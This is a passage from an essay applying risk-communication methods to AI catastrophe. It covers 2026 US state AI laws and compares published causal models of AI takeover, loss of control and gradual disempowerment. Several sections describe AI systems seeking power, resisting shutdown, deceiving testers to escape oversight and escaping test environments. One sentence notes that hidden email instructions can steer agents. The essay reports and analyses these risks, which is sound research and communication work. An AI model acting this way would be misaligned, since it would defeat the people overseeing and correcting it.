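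Climate experts often give people long lists of actions without saying which ones matter. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin note that people then keep switching off lights, which saves relatively little energy. A list of options on AI could also lead people to choose actions that do little, unless it shows what each one can influence.

| Option | Example from late 2026 | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|
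| Vote | Californians chose a new governor and legislature in November | Who makes the rules, though AI is one issue among many |
| Support or oppose a bill, usually by contacting a representative | A Californian bill to pace AI development | Whether a particular rule passes, and in what form |
| Answer a consultation | California must publish criteria for AI auditors by May 2027 and may ask for comments first | The details of a rule |
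| Sign a petition | Any petition for or against a limit on AI development | How much support officials think a rule has |
| Report a suspected incident | New York accepts reports from anyone | Whether officials hear of a danger |
| Choose an employer | A job at an AI company, an auditor or a state agency | Which organisations get skilled people |
| Grant or refuse permissions to an AI agent | Letting a program send email or make payments | Mostly the user's own affairs |

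### What is still undecided

Citizens have much less to decide about a bill once it has passed. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The audits and most other duties begin only in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Residents could still press for changes before then.

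To do that sensibly, she would have to know what an auditor checks. Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework. Someone who hears "independent audit" may imagine an inspector certifying that the AI is safe, which is a much larger claim. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

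Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that aligned it with a Californian law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risks, and every developer the act covers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, a threshold far below AI catastrophe as defined here. A New Yorker who hears that companies now assess "catastrophic risk" could wrongly conclude that the state is controlling the risk of human extinction.

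Under New York's RAISE Act, any member of the public may report a suspected critical incident to the new state office that runs the scheme, but few people outside the industry will ever see one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a wrong answer or a malfunction doesn't automatically count as a critical incident, and that the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

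California has left the most decisions open. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up state-approved auditors for AI, and a second law that creates a register of auditors. The audits are voluntary, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, though having had one may help a company if somebody sues it. A Californian who saw only the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* would probably think that audits were now compulsory. This mistake matters in the same way as the toxic-waste idea about radon, because a person who believes that the state already requires audits will see little point in a bill to require them.

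Such a bill may come soon. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a panel of outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones: state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. None of this is law, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that on 1 December Newsom promised an order telling state agencies to start preparing anyway. State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and his colleague Jerry McNerney has proposed one to make safety evaluations mandatory.

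Some of the pressure comes from the industry. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators with broad access inside every leading AI company. He argues for the Californian plan and would go further.

People in other states can also tell their members of Congress whether to let state AI laws stand. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding those laws. Wiblin says that only an act of Congress could do so and that the courts are now the greater danger to California's rules. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, New York and California make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so Congress's choice may affect the products people use in other states.

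### One telephone call

Suppose a Californian is deciding whether to call her state senator about the cap. She could ask for an immediate cap, ask for the standby power that the November report recommends, argue against both, or not call. A fact belongs in her briefing if learning that it was false could change her choice.

She needs to know what the cap would limit. Wiblin describes it as a ceiling on the share of computing power that a company may use to have AI do AI research. It wouldn't restrict the chatbot on her phone, and she might mistakenly oppose it if she thought it would. She also needs to know the arguments on each side. Supporters fear that systems which improve themselves will change faster than people can check them. An opponent could answer that a cap would slow useful research, including safety research, to prevent a danger that might never arise. Wiblin concedes that companies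 might relabel their work to escape a loosely drafted cap.

An ordinary person's choice between an immediate cap and a standby power probably depends most on when she expects full recursive self-improvement. Wiblin thinks it could become possible by the summer of 2027, in which case a power that the state must first decide to use might come too late. Someone who expects it in twenty years loses little by waiting. Specialists disagree widely about the timing, so a fair briefing would have to include the range of their views.

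When a law takes effect matters for the same reason. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The governor can also call a special session. Wiblin says that a law passed in one would take effect about three months after the session closed, and the state constitution supports this unless the legislature passes the law as an urgency measure, although CalMatters reports that the law would take effect immediately.

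Finally, she needs to know whom to call. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli says that lawmakers will meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Micheli thinks a December special session is unlikely, so a call to Newsom would probably come too late. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown, but Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap. A call to Becerra's office or to a newly elected legislator would therefore be about a question that is still open.

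She doesn't need to know how neural networks learn, how many operations it takes to train a regulated model, how large New York's fines are or who sat on the panel. She also doesn't need to decide whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a hundred if she would want the cap either way.

An actual campaign gives callers much less information. AI Special Session's *Newsom* is a web page asking Californians to make three calls in about five minutes. The campaigners want the cap to start now. They quote and answer the report's advice against imposing one immediately, but they leave out the report's reasons. After a few short paragraphs they declare, "You now know enough to make your calls!" That may be true of readers who already wanted a cap, but undecided readers have heard only one side and learned nothing about when the law would start. Someone would have to interview Californians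 to find out how many of these facts they already know.

### Permissions for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give one access to her email, and whether to let it send messages or only draft them. She needs to know what else it could reach from there, since whoever controls an inbox can often reset the passwords to other accounts. She also needs to know which actions she can't undo, whether the agent will ask before taking them, and how to revoke its access. Finally, she should know that a stranger may be able to steer the agent by hiding instructions in an email it reads. This information would fit on a card. The card could leave out recursive self-improvement, the November report and the arguments about extinction, because they don't affect which permissions she should grant.

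Advice about permissions is useful, but it has little to do with AI catastrophe. Random Lengths News describes dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. No private user's settings could have prevented those incidents. If a leaflet on catastrophe ended with advice about permissions, readers might change their settings and feel that they had done their part.

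The permissions people give AI agents are more directly relevant to a gradual loss of human influence, but managers and officials make the important choices about them. A manager who lets an agent screen job applicants should ask whether anyone will still be able to do the work, or overrule the agent, in five years, though her decision covers only one firm among millions.

### Does one person's choice matter?

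That difficulty applies to nearly every option in the table. A homeowner who repairs her basement changes her own risk. A Californian who studies the cap for a week and then votes or telephones will almost certainly see the same outcome as if she had done nothing. Economists call her decision not to bother *rational ignorance*. If they are right, the method has no decision to serve, and a careful choice of facts for her briefing is wasted work. (Whether a sense of powerlessness also makes people ignore alarming messages is a separate, psychological question.)

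One reply is that a small chance of deciding something large can still be worth having. Suppose a million other people vote in a referendum on the cap, and every total from 450,000 to 550,000 yes votes among them is equally likely. Her vote decides the result only if the others split evenly, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the result matters to ten million people, her vote does as much on average as a choice certain to affect a hundred of them. That may be reason enough to spend a week reading if she cares about those people, but not if she cares only about herself. This estimate depends heavily on the race being close, and falls to practically nothing if everyone expects the cap to win by twenty points.

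The calculation also assumes that she picks the right side. If her judgment is no better than chance, she is as likely to do harm as good, and the expected benefit of her vote is zero. So this argument gives her a stronger reason to be well informed than to vote. Calling a state senator may give her a better chance of making a difference, since far fewer people call one than vote for one, but the office may give little weight to callers who all read from the same script.

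The objection is even weaker for the person writing the leaflet. She may reach 100,000 readers, so a small improvement in each reader's judgment adds up. Her errors add up too, because a mistaken leaflet misleads all its readers in the same direction, and their errors don't partly cancel out as independent errors would.

Another reply appeals to duty. The National Research Council committee called an informed electorate a central premise of democratic government, and Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin consider it ethically imperative that people get the science relevant to their decisions. Both place the duty on those who hold the information, and the committee said that citizens need not take part in an agency's discussions. An argument that citizens have a duty to learn would also need the premise that voters help impose rules on other people and owe them some care, much as a juror owes the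 defendant her attention even when the other eleven have made up their minds.

I think this is right as far as it goes, but nobody can study every bill.

A voter may reasonably follow a party, a newspaper or a campaign group instead. She then most needs to know whether it deserves her trust, and an influence diagram of the hazard would contain almost nothing about that.

The remaining reply is that people want to understand what is happening, whether or not they can change it. Fischhoff allowed for this when he offered the approach to people who only hope to follow a public debate. The November report, for instance, proposes that companies test whether a model might resist being shut down, or copy its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer. Someone who pictures a shutdown as pulling out a plug will find that baffling, and an interview would reveal that picture.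 But curiosity has no natural limit, so a writer serving it has to decide what to include from what readers ask about, whereas a writer informing a decision can stop when no further fact would change it.

### Legislators and company staff

California's 120 state legislators decide the wording that a caller can only ask for, so their choices clearly matter. A caller can get by knowing that companies shouldn't choose their own auditors, but a legislator has to decide who will choose and pay them. Rif Saurous, of the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. Legislators also need to know how a company might challenge the law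 in court. Wiblin expects claims about free speech, California regulating beyond its borders, and due process in emergency shutdowns.

The mental-models approach may work best for staff of AI companies, because a single employee is sometimes the only person who has seen a problem. She must recognise that it is a reportable incident and decide whether to speak up. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* gives one example of a reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight, outside a controlled test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer who thinks of incidents as injuries or stolen data could see this happen and file it as an ordinary bug.

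An engineer might also wait to report an incident until she is sure it happened. In New York, a developer's 72-hour reporting period starts once it has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be well before any investigation ends. A message for engineers should state this prominently and explain what legal protection they have. California's 2025 law already covers whistleblowers at the companies it regulates, while the Illinois ban on retaliation begins in 2028. The November panel wanted California to extend its protection to contractors and former employees, so a contractor who assumes she is already covered should get legal advice before reporting anything.

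## Which causal models of AI catastrophe could serve as the expert model?

A writer who has chosen which decision to help readers make, such as whether to support a cap on AI systems doing AI research, still needs a chart of how the harm would come about. Radon researchers could build theirs from geology, building science and medicine. No chart of AI catastrophe is as widely accepted among specialists, but several people have published accounts of how AI could lead to disaster. Any of these might do as a first draft, though they were written for other specialists, regulators or companies rather than to prepare for interviews with the public.

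The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers from some thirty governments, has the broadest official grouping of the dangers. It sorts them into malicious use, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, such as job losses and threats to human autonomy. These headings roughly match misuse, loss of control and gradual loss of human influence, so a team could use them to check that it hasn't left out a whole class of catastrophe. But they don't show how one event leads to another. A coder could file "AI will take all the jobs" under systemic risks without learning what the speaker thinks would happen next.

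A usable expert model has to show what leads to what, because interviewers are trying to learn lay people's beliefs about cause and effect. It also has to show where somebody could step in, or a writer can't connect it to a decision. Coders have to be able to match ordinary remarks to its parts. Its users have to know whose views it leaves out, or they will mistake the experts' omissions for lay errors.

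### Chains that end in a takeover

The best-known causal chain, from Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is already dated because it was written before ChatGPT existed. Carlsmith, who was then working on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for worrying about loss of control into six premises that would all have to come true by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

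| Premise, in plain words | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to release | 40% | 20.8% |
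| Some released systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. The lowest and highest values he found plausible for the premises gave results of about 1 and about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

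Each extra premise also tends to lower the total probability, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. An argument with ten premises at 90 per cent each comes out at 35 per cent, even if its author would have said 60 per cent when asked about the conclusion directly. Carlsmith points out, however, that a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, which makes his total a lower bound.

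The chain works well as a causal account because each premise depends on the ones before it. It is less useful for showing where to intervene, and Carlsmith says explicitly that he isn't assessing interventions. Because the total is a product of six probabilities, halving any one of them halves the total, so the figures alone give no reason to prefer one remedy. Choosing a remedy would also require knowing which premise a law could change, and by how much.

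Coding interviews onto the chain would be hard because its third premise compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. People asked how AI might go wrong are unlikely to volunteer that comparison. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument in a way that suits interviews better, separating the claim that some systems will develop goals that conflict with ours from the claim that such systems will seek power. Lay people may well accept the first claim but not the second, since it is much easier to believe that a machine could have the wrong goal than that it would want power.

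The argument that AI systems would seek power rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off or takes away its computers, so whatever the task, it has a reason to prevent both. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid cleanup. Participants in the carbon-storage interviews reasoned from nuclear waste and Three Mile Island. Anyone who reasoned about AI the same way would expect a leak or an explosion and wouldn't expect the hazard to resist containment.

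Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, starts from what a machine would have to be able to do. (He also co-wrote the 2016 chart of routes to a superintelligence catastrophe, and this later analysis appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.) He lists six abilities from earlier writing on AI takeover: improving its own intelligence, forming strategies, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing economic value. The seventh item is having dangerous goals. The risk is then a product of two terms:

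risk = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, given the ability)

The first term depends on the six abilities, though Baum doesn't specify how, and the second depends on the goals. He then compared the six abilities with those of the language models of 2023 and early 2024. The models showed some of each ability but fell well short, above all in strategy. GPT-4 struggled even to write a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. He concluded that the chance of those models taking over was low, perhaps very low.

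That verdict applies only to those models, so someone has to repeat the comparison with each generation. The entry for hacking is already out of date. Baum described models used as tools by human operators, but by 2026 models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Coders would find Baum's list easy to use, because people talk readily about what AI can and can't do. But Baum says the abilities on it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. The list also omits human actors such as companies, regulators and customers, so a person who thinks that competition between companies is the real danger would score zero. In practice, the list is useful as a set of warning signs. Baum suggests watching for increases in the abilities, and perhaps halting research if increases appear.

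### From a hazard to a harm

Safety engineers usually begin with a hazard and trace what it could lead to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six commonly discussed dangers, with a short flowchart for each that marks places to intervene.

| Danger | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where to step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model that can help make them | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | Limit what the tool can do; prepare for a pandemic |
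| Cyberattack | A model that can attack computers | An attack | Damage to vital services or supply chains | Limit the model; strengthen defences; contain the damage |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | It makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Almost entirely before the system exists |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy | Mostly afterwards, by managing AI's use and meeting people's needs |
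| Environmental harm | Energy-hungry data centres | More use of high-carbon energy | Damage to the climate | Efficiency, clean power, carbon removal |
| Geopolitical conflict | Tension from an AI race | Almost any trigger | War | Diplomacy |

This candidate looks the most like the radon diagram built by the exposure-to-effects method, and it is the most helpful for seeing where people could intervene. The right-hand column also shows why one leaflet can't cover every scenario. A reader worried about biological weapons can support interventions at several stages, from screening the users of a design tool to stocking vaccines. For a sudden takeover, nearly all the chances to intervene come before anyone builds the system, so the most important fact is how soon it might exist.

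The pathways are not equally well supported. The biological one draws on studies of what AI adds to steps that weapon-makers already take. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and Chin concedes that some people will find it unrealistic. He says that writers on this danger have mostly argued that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence and have spent less effort on the physical steps that would lead to it. A lay person who asks how AI would actually kill us is therefore asking about a gap in the experts' own chart.

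Chin pairs each danger with a historical event: the 2001 anthrax letters for biological attack, the 1973 coup in Chile for sudden takeover, and the 2010 Flash Crash for gradual loss of control. In the Flash Crash, automated trading helped wipe almost a trillion dollars off American share prices, and the market recovered within half an hour. His point is that traders had spent years handing over control to algorithms before the crash. But a communicator who used the example could easily teach people that such failures are brief and correct themselves.

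None of these flowcharts has numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to supply them in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. (Malcolm Murray, of the nonprofit SaferAI, is not the Murray who evaluated the video *Seventeen Days*.) They estimate the risk from an attack by multiplying four factors: how many groups attempt it, how many times a year each group tries, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

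Some invented figures show how this works. If ten criminal groups each attack hospitals twice a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs $100 million, the expected damage is 10 × 2 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $100 million a year. If AI lets fifteen groups make four attempts each and doubles their success rate, the expected damage rises to $600 million a year, of which AI accounts for $500 million. The additional attempts contribute more to the increase than the higher success rate does, which can help a hospital decide what to defend against.

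Real figures for most of these factors don't exist, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. They use a version of the Delphi method, in which specialists make separate estimates, discuss them and revise them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. The team first estimates the risk without AI, then asks how much an AI model with a given score on some test would raise each factor, and simulates thousands of combinations to get a range of possible results. The team is also trying language models as extra estimators, after checking them against human experts.

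The method breaks a scenario into steps, and interviewers could ask in plain language who would carry out each step, how often, and what would stop them. Two experts who differ on the total can also see which factor they disagree about. The team has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks and hopes to extend it to loss of control, but does not claim that it suits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

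Loss of control also looks difficult because, unlike cybercrime, it has no record without AI to serve as a baseline. Baum warns about asking experts at all, because nobody has expert-level understanding of some subjects, and the probability of an AI takeover may be one of them. He cites a 2014 paper by Granger Morgan, one of the engineers behind the mental-models approach.

### Losing influence by degrees

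Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe with no attacker and no moment of takeover. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies want customers with money, and customers have money mainly because employers need their work. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

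Then AI starts to do the work better and more cheaply. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does people's influence as customers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states have had, and automated police and armies don't refuse orders. These effects reinforce one another, because companies use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still. Eventually people can't command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps can't feed themselves, though Kulveit and colleagues suggest that life might look prosperous before then.

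*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a build-up similar to Kulveit's but a different ending. It contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers have got into household devices, surveillance has eroded trust and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these harms might have been survivable alone. The different ending matters because someone watching for Kasirzadeh's kind of crisis could live comfortably through Kulveit's version without noticing anything wrong.

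These accounts are causal, but they contain many loops, and an influence diagram can't contain any. An analyst has to unroll each loop into time periods, so that company wealth this decade affects law this decade, which affects company wealth next decade. Three systems over three decades already require nine nodes, not counting the causes within each system.

The account is also unusual in that the problem weakens people's ability to intervene. The citizen's vote and spending lose influence over time, so the same choice has less effect the later she makes it, whereas radon in a basement doesn't weaken the owner's ability to install a fan. Remedies can also reduce people's influence. If the state taxes AI to pay everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting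 AI's, and strengthening democratic control, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

People's ordinary remarks about AI fit this model better than any other. Many Americans in the surveys worried about jobs, dulled abilities and lost connections, which are all parts of the model. This close fit may be a weakness, because nearly any complaint about AI would match some part of the model. A coder might credit someone who only dislikes customer-service chatbots with understanding the loss of human influence.

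Another objection comes from within the same literature. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the gradual accounts rest on an unstated assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If AI damages the economy and institutions that pay for its development, progress might stall before people lose all their influence. The last step in both accounts would then be wrong, though the damage along the way could still be severe.

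### An account with some of the links cut

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject several of these links in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which was powerful but slow to spread. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change their layouts and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a new ability in a laboratory from a product that uses it, and from the reorganisation of work around that product. They argue that organisations adopt new technology most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so a leap in AI's abilities wouldn't quickly give it control over anything important.

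They also argue that a system's power depends on what people let it do, rather than on how clever it is. They think a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would first fail at many small tasks, so nobody would trust it with a large one. They look for defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a polite email doesn't show whether the email is part of a fraud, so mail filters and trained staff may protect people better than a refusal by the model. They worry about inequality, concentrated power and weakened democracy, which overlap with the concerns in the gradual accounts.

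This is also a causal model, and its parts are easy to recognise in conversation, as when someone says, "My office still hasn't worked out the last software they bought." It also suggests where to act, mostly downstream, in hospitals, banks and courts. Its evidence comes from earlier technologies, and AI may not follow the same pattern. An AI agent can use the websites and programs that people already use, so nobody needs to rebuild a factory for it.

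Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations into handing control to AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and fear of failure to hold organisations back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If that share climbed steeply even in medicine and finance, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity would look weak.

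Here are the candidates against the tests.

| Candidate | Causal, or a list? | Shows where to step in? | Can coders use it? | Whose views does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Causal, one path | Not in the premises | With difficulty | People who think the danger lies in misuse or in slow change; he notes that most people he discusses it with are already worried |
| Chin | Causal, six short paths | Yes, for each | Fairly easily | Those who doubt that a superintelligence is possible |
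| Murray and colleagues | Causal, in measurable steps | Yes, for attacks | Step by step | Anyone whose concern isn't a discrete event |
| Baum | A list of abilities, joined by one equation | Warning signs only | Easily | Everyone who blames people or companies |
| Kulveit and colleagues; Kasirzadeh | Causal, with loops | Broadly | Too easily | Those who expect AI progress to stall or institutions to adapt |
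| Narayanan and Kapoor | Causal, with links removed | Yes, mostly downstream | Easily | Those who expect AI to improve itself rapidly |

No model in the table is good in every column. Chin's comes closest for misuse. For loss of control, Carlsmith's chain has the clearest order and end point, and redrawing it can partly fix its faults.

### A ten-node diagram

The diagram below, with ten nodes and sixteen arrows, follows Carlsmith's causal route to catastrophe but replaces his premises with factors that can go up or down. It also adds a choice for a citizen and factors he discusses around the premises, such as competition, testing and society's ability to correct a failure. The redrawing and the judgments about evidence are mine.

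| Node | Arrows come from | Evidence for those links |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citizen's choice: support, oppose or ignore a rule on AI | None; it is a decision | Not applicable |
| 2. Rules that developers must follow | 1 | Legislatures do pass AI laws; one person's effect is tiny |
| 3. Competition among companies and countries | None | Not applicable |
| 4. What AI systems can do | 2, 3 | Good for competition, which pays for computing power; none for a cap, which nobody has tried |
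| 5. Mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions | None | Not applicable |
| 6. What tests reveal before release | 2, 4, 5 | Partial: in one game, more advanced models deceived better; the new audit laws are too recent to judge |
| 7. Release of a system that would seek power | 3, 5, 6 | Mostly argument from incentives |
| 8. A serious incident in which a system seeks power | 4, 7 | Small incidents only, nothing near a trillion dollars |
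| 9. People's ability to correct it or shut it down | 2, 4, 8 | Good for ordinary software; mostly argument for a capable system that resists |
| 10. Lasting loss of human control | 8, 9 | None; it has never happened |

The diagram leaves out some causal links. Hurried companies may get their systems' goals wrong more often, which would add an arrow from 3 to 5. A serious incident would also lead to new rules, but an arrow from 8 back to 2 would make a loop. Node 2 therefore covers only the rules in force before the incident, and node 9 covers whatever people do afterwards.

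The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. For radon, it was strong where it mattered most, on the link between exposure and lung cancer, because doctors had counted cases among miners who breathed the gas at work. For AI catastrophe, the early links are the familiar ones, and the last two arrows rest on reasoning alone. An honest communicator would say so, and wouldn't treat the good evidence that AI is improving quickly as evidence about what happens when people try to switch it off.

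The diagram does help with the Californian caller's decision, because the proposals she has heard about act on different parts of it. A cap on AI doing AI research acts on what systems can do (4), compulsory independent testing acts on what tests reveal (6), and an emergency shutdown power acts on people's ability to correct a failure (9). Testing may seem enough to her if she believes that testers will catch a dangerous system. But if she thinks a capable system could fool them, she has a reason to want one of the other measures as well, and the evidence on deception is then worth a paragraph in her leaflet.

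EleutherAI, an AI research group, proposes using a model to estimate the effects of policies such as slowing down or relying on liability, which people now compare by intuition. A crude version is possible even with Carlsmith's original chain of premises. If compulsory testing cut his fourth premise from 65 to 50 per cent, his total would fall from 5.1 to 4.0 per cent. That result is no more reliable than the guess of 50 per cent, but anyone recommending the policy would have to make such a guess to do the calculation.

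Narayanan and Kapoor could use most of the same diagram, but they would insist on an eleventh node, between release and serious incident, for how much real responsibility organisations give the system. They would expect that responsibility to stay low for a long time. Including the node would be sensible whether or not they are right, because interviewees will bring up the topic.

A coder would assign a likely interview remark such as "They'd just pull the plug" to node 9. "It's an arms race" goes to node 3, and the interviewer should ask what the race leads to. "A computer only does what someone programmed it to do" goes to node 5, where it conflicts with the expert view because developers of current systems reward good behaviour in training and don't write the goals in directly.

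The belief that AI will "wake up and start to hate us" does not belong on the diagram, because the argument for loss of control depends only on an AI having a goal and being able to plan, not on consciousness or hatred. This could be the most useful misconception to look for, since people who are sure that machines can't feel anything may conclude that the whole danger is science fiction. No study has yet shown how common the belief is.

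A father's remark that his daughter can no longer write an essay without a chatbot doesn't fit on the diagram either, because it belongs to the gradual accounts. A team that wants to interview people about AI catastrophe in general therefore needs at least three diagrams, one each for misuse, loss of control and gradual loss of influence. The first four nodes, from the citizen's choice to what AI systems can do, could appear in all three.

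## Can the method work when experts disagree about AI danger?

Some specialists would accept the whole chain from competition between companies to a lasting loss of human control, and others would accept only the first half. A team has to decide how to handle this disagreement before its first interview, because the expert model determines which lay beliefs count as mistakes. The team can start by finding out how many specialists disagree and about what.

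### What surveys of experts have found

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He based the statements on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks, 37 per cent thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

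Respondents who gave one sceptical answer tended to give others, and they wanted advanced AI sooner. Field describes two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, but they overlap more than their names suggest. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. The sample included very few AI safety researchers, the group that rejected the sceptical statements most firmly. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

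Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. He asked people how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

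The idea that sceptical experts only need to hear the arguments is the deficit model again, with experts as the ignorant audience, and there is little evidence for it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change in anyone's views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the deficit model.

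*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey from the summer of 2024, which used an open question to ask researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4 per cent named existential risk. More than twice as many named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or jobs (7.1 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

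In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median answer of 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

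Both surveys questioned people who had published AI research, within months of each other, yet one suggests that 3 per cent are worried about extinction and the other suggests about half are. The results are compatible, because a researcher can believe there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news in the next election. O'Donovan and colleagues asked which worry came first, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of an outcome it had named. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves them no room to frame the risk differently. But an open question reveals nothing about a person's second or third worry.

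The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautions against relying on the figure alone in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Another 4.0 per cent worried about keeping AI aligned with human interests or under control, and 1.0 per cent about people losing the power to make decisions. Counting these answers would bring the total to at most 8.4 per cent. Karanam adds that few of those who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant, so someone afraid of an engineered plague may be in the same category as someone afraid of scams.

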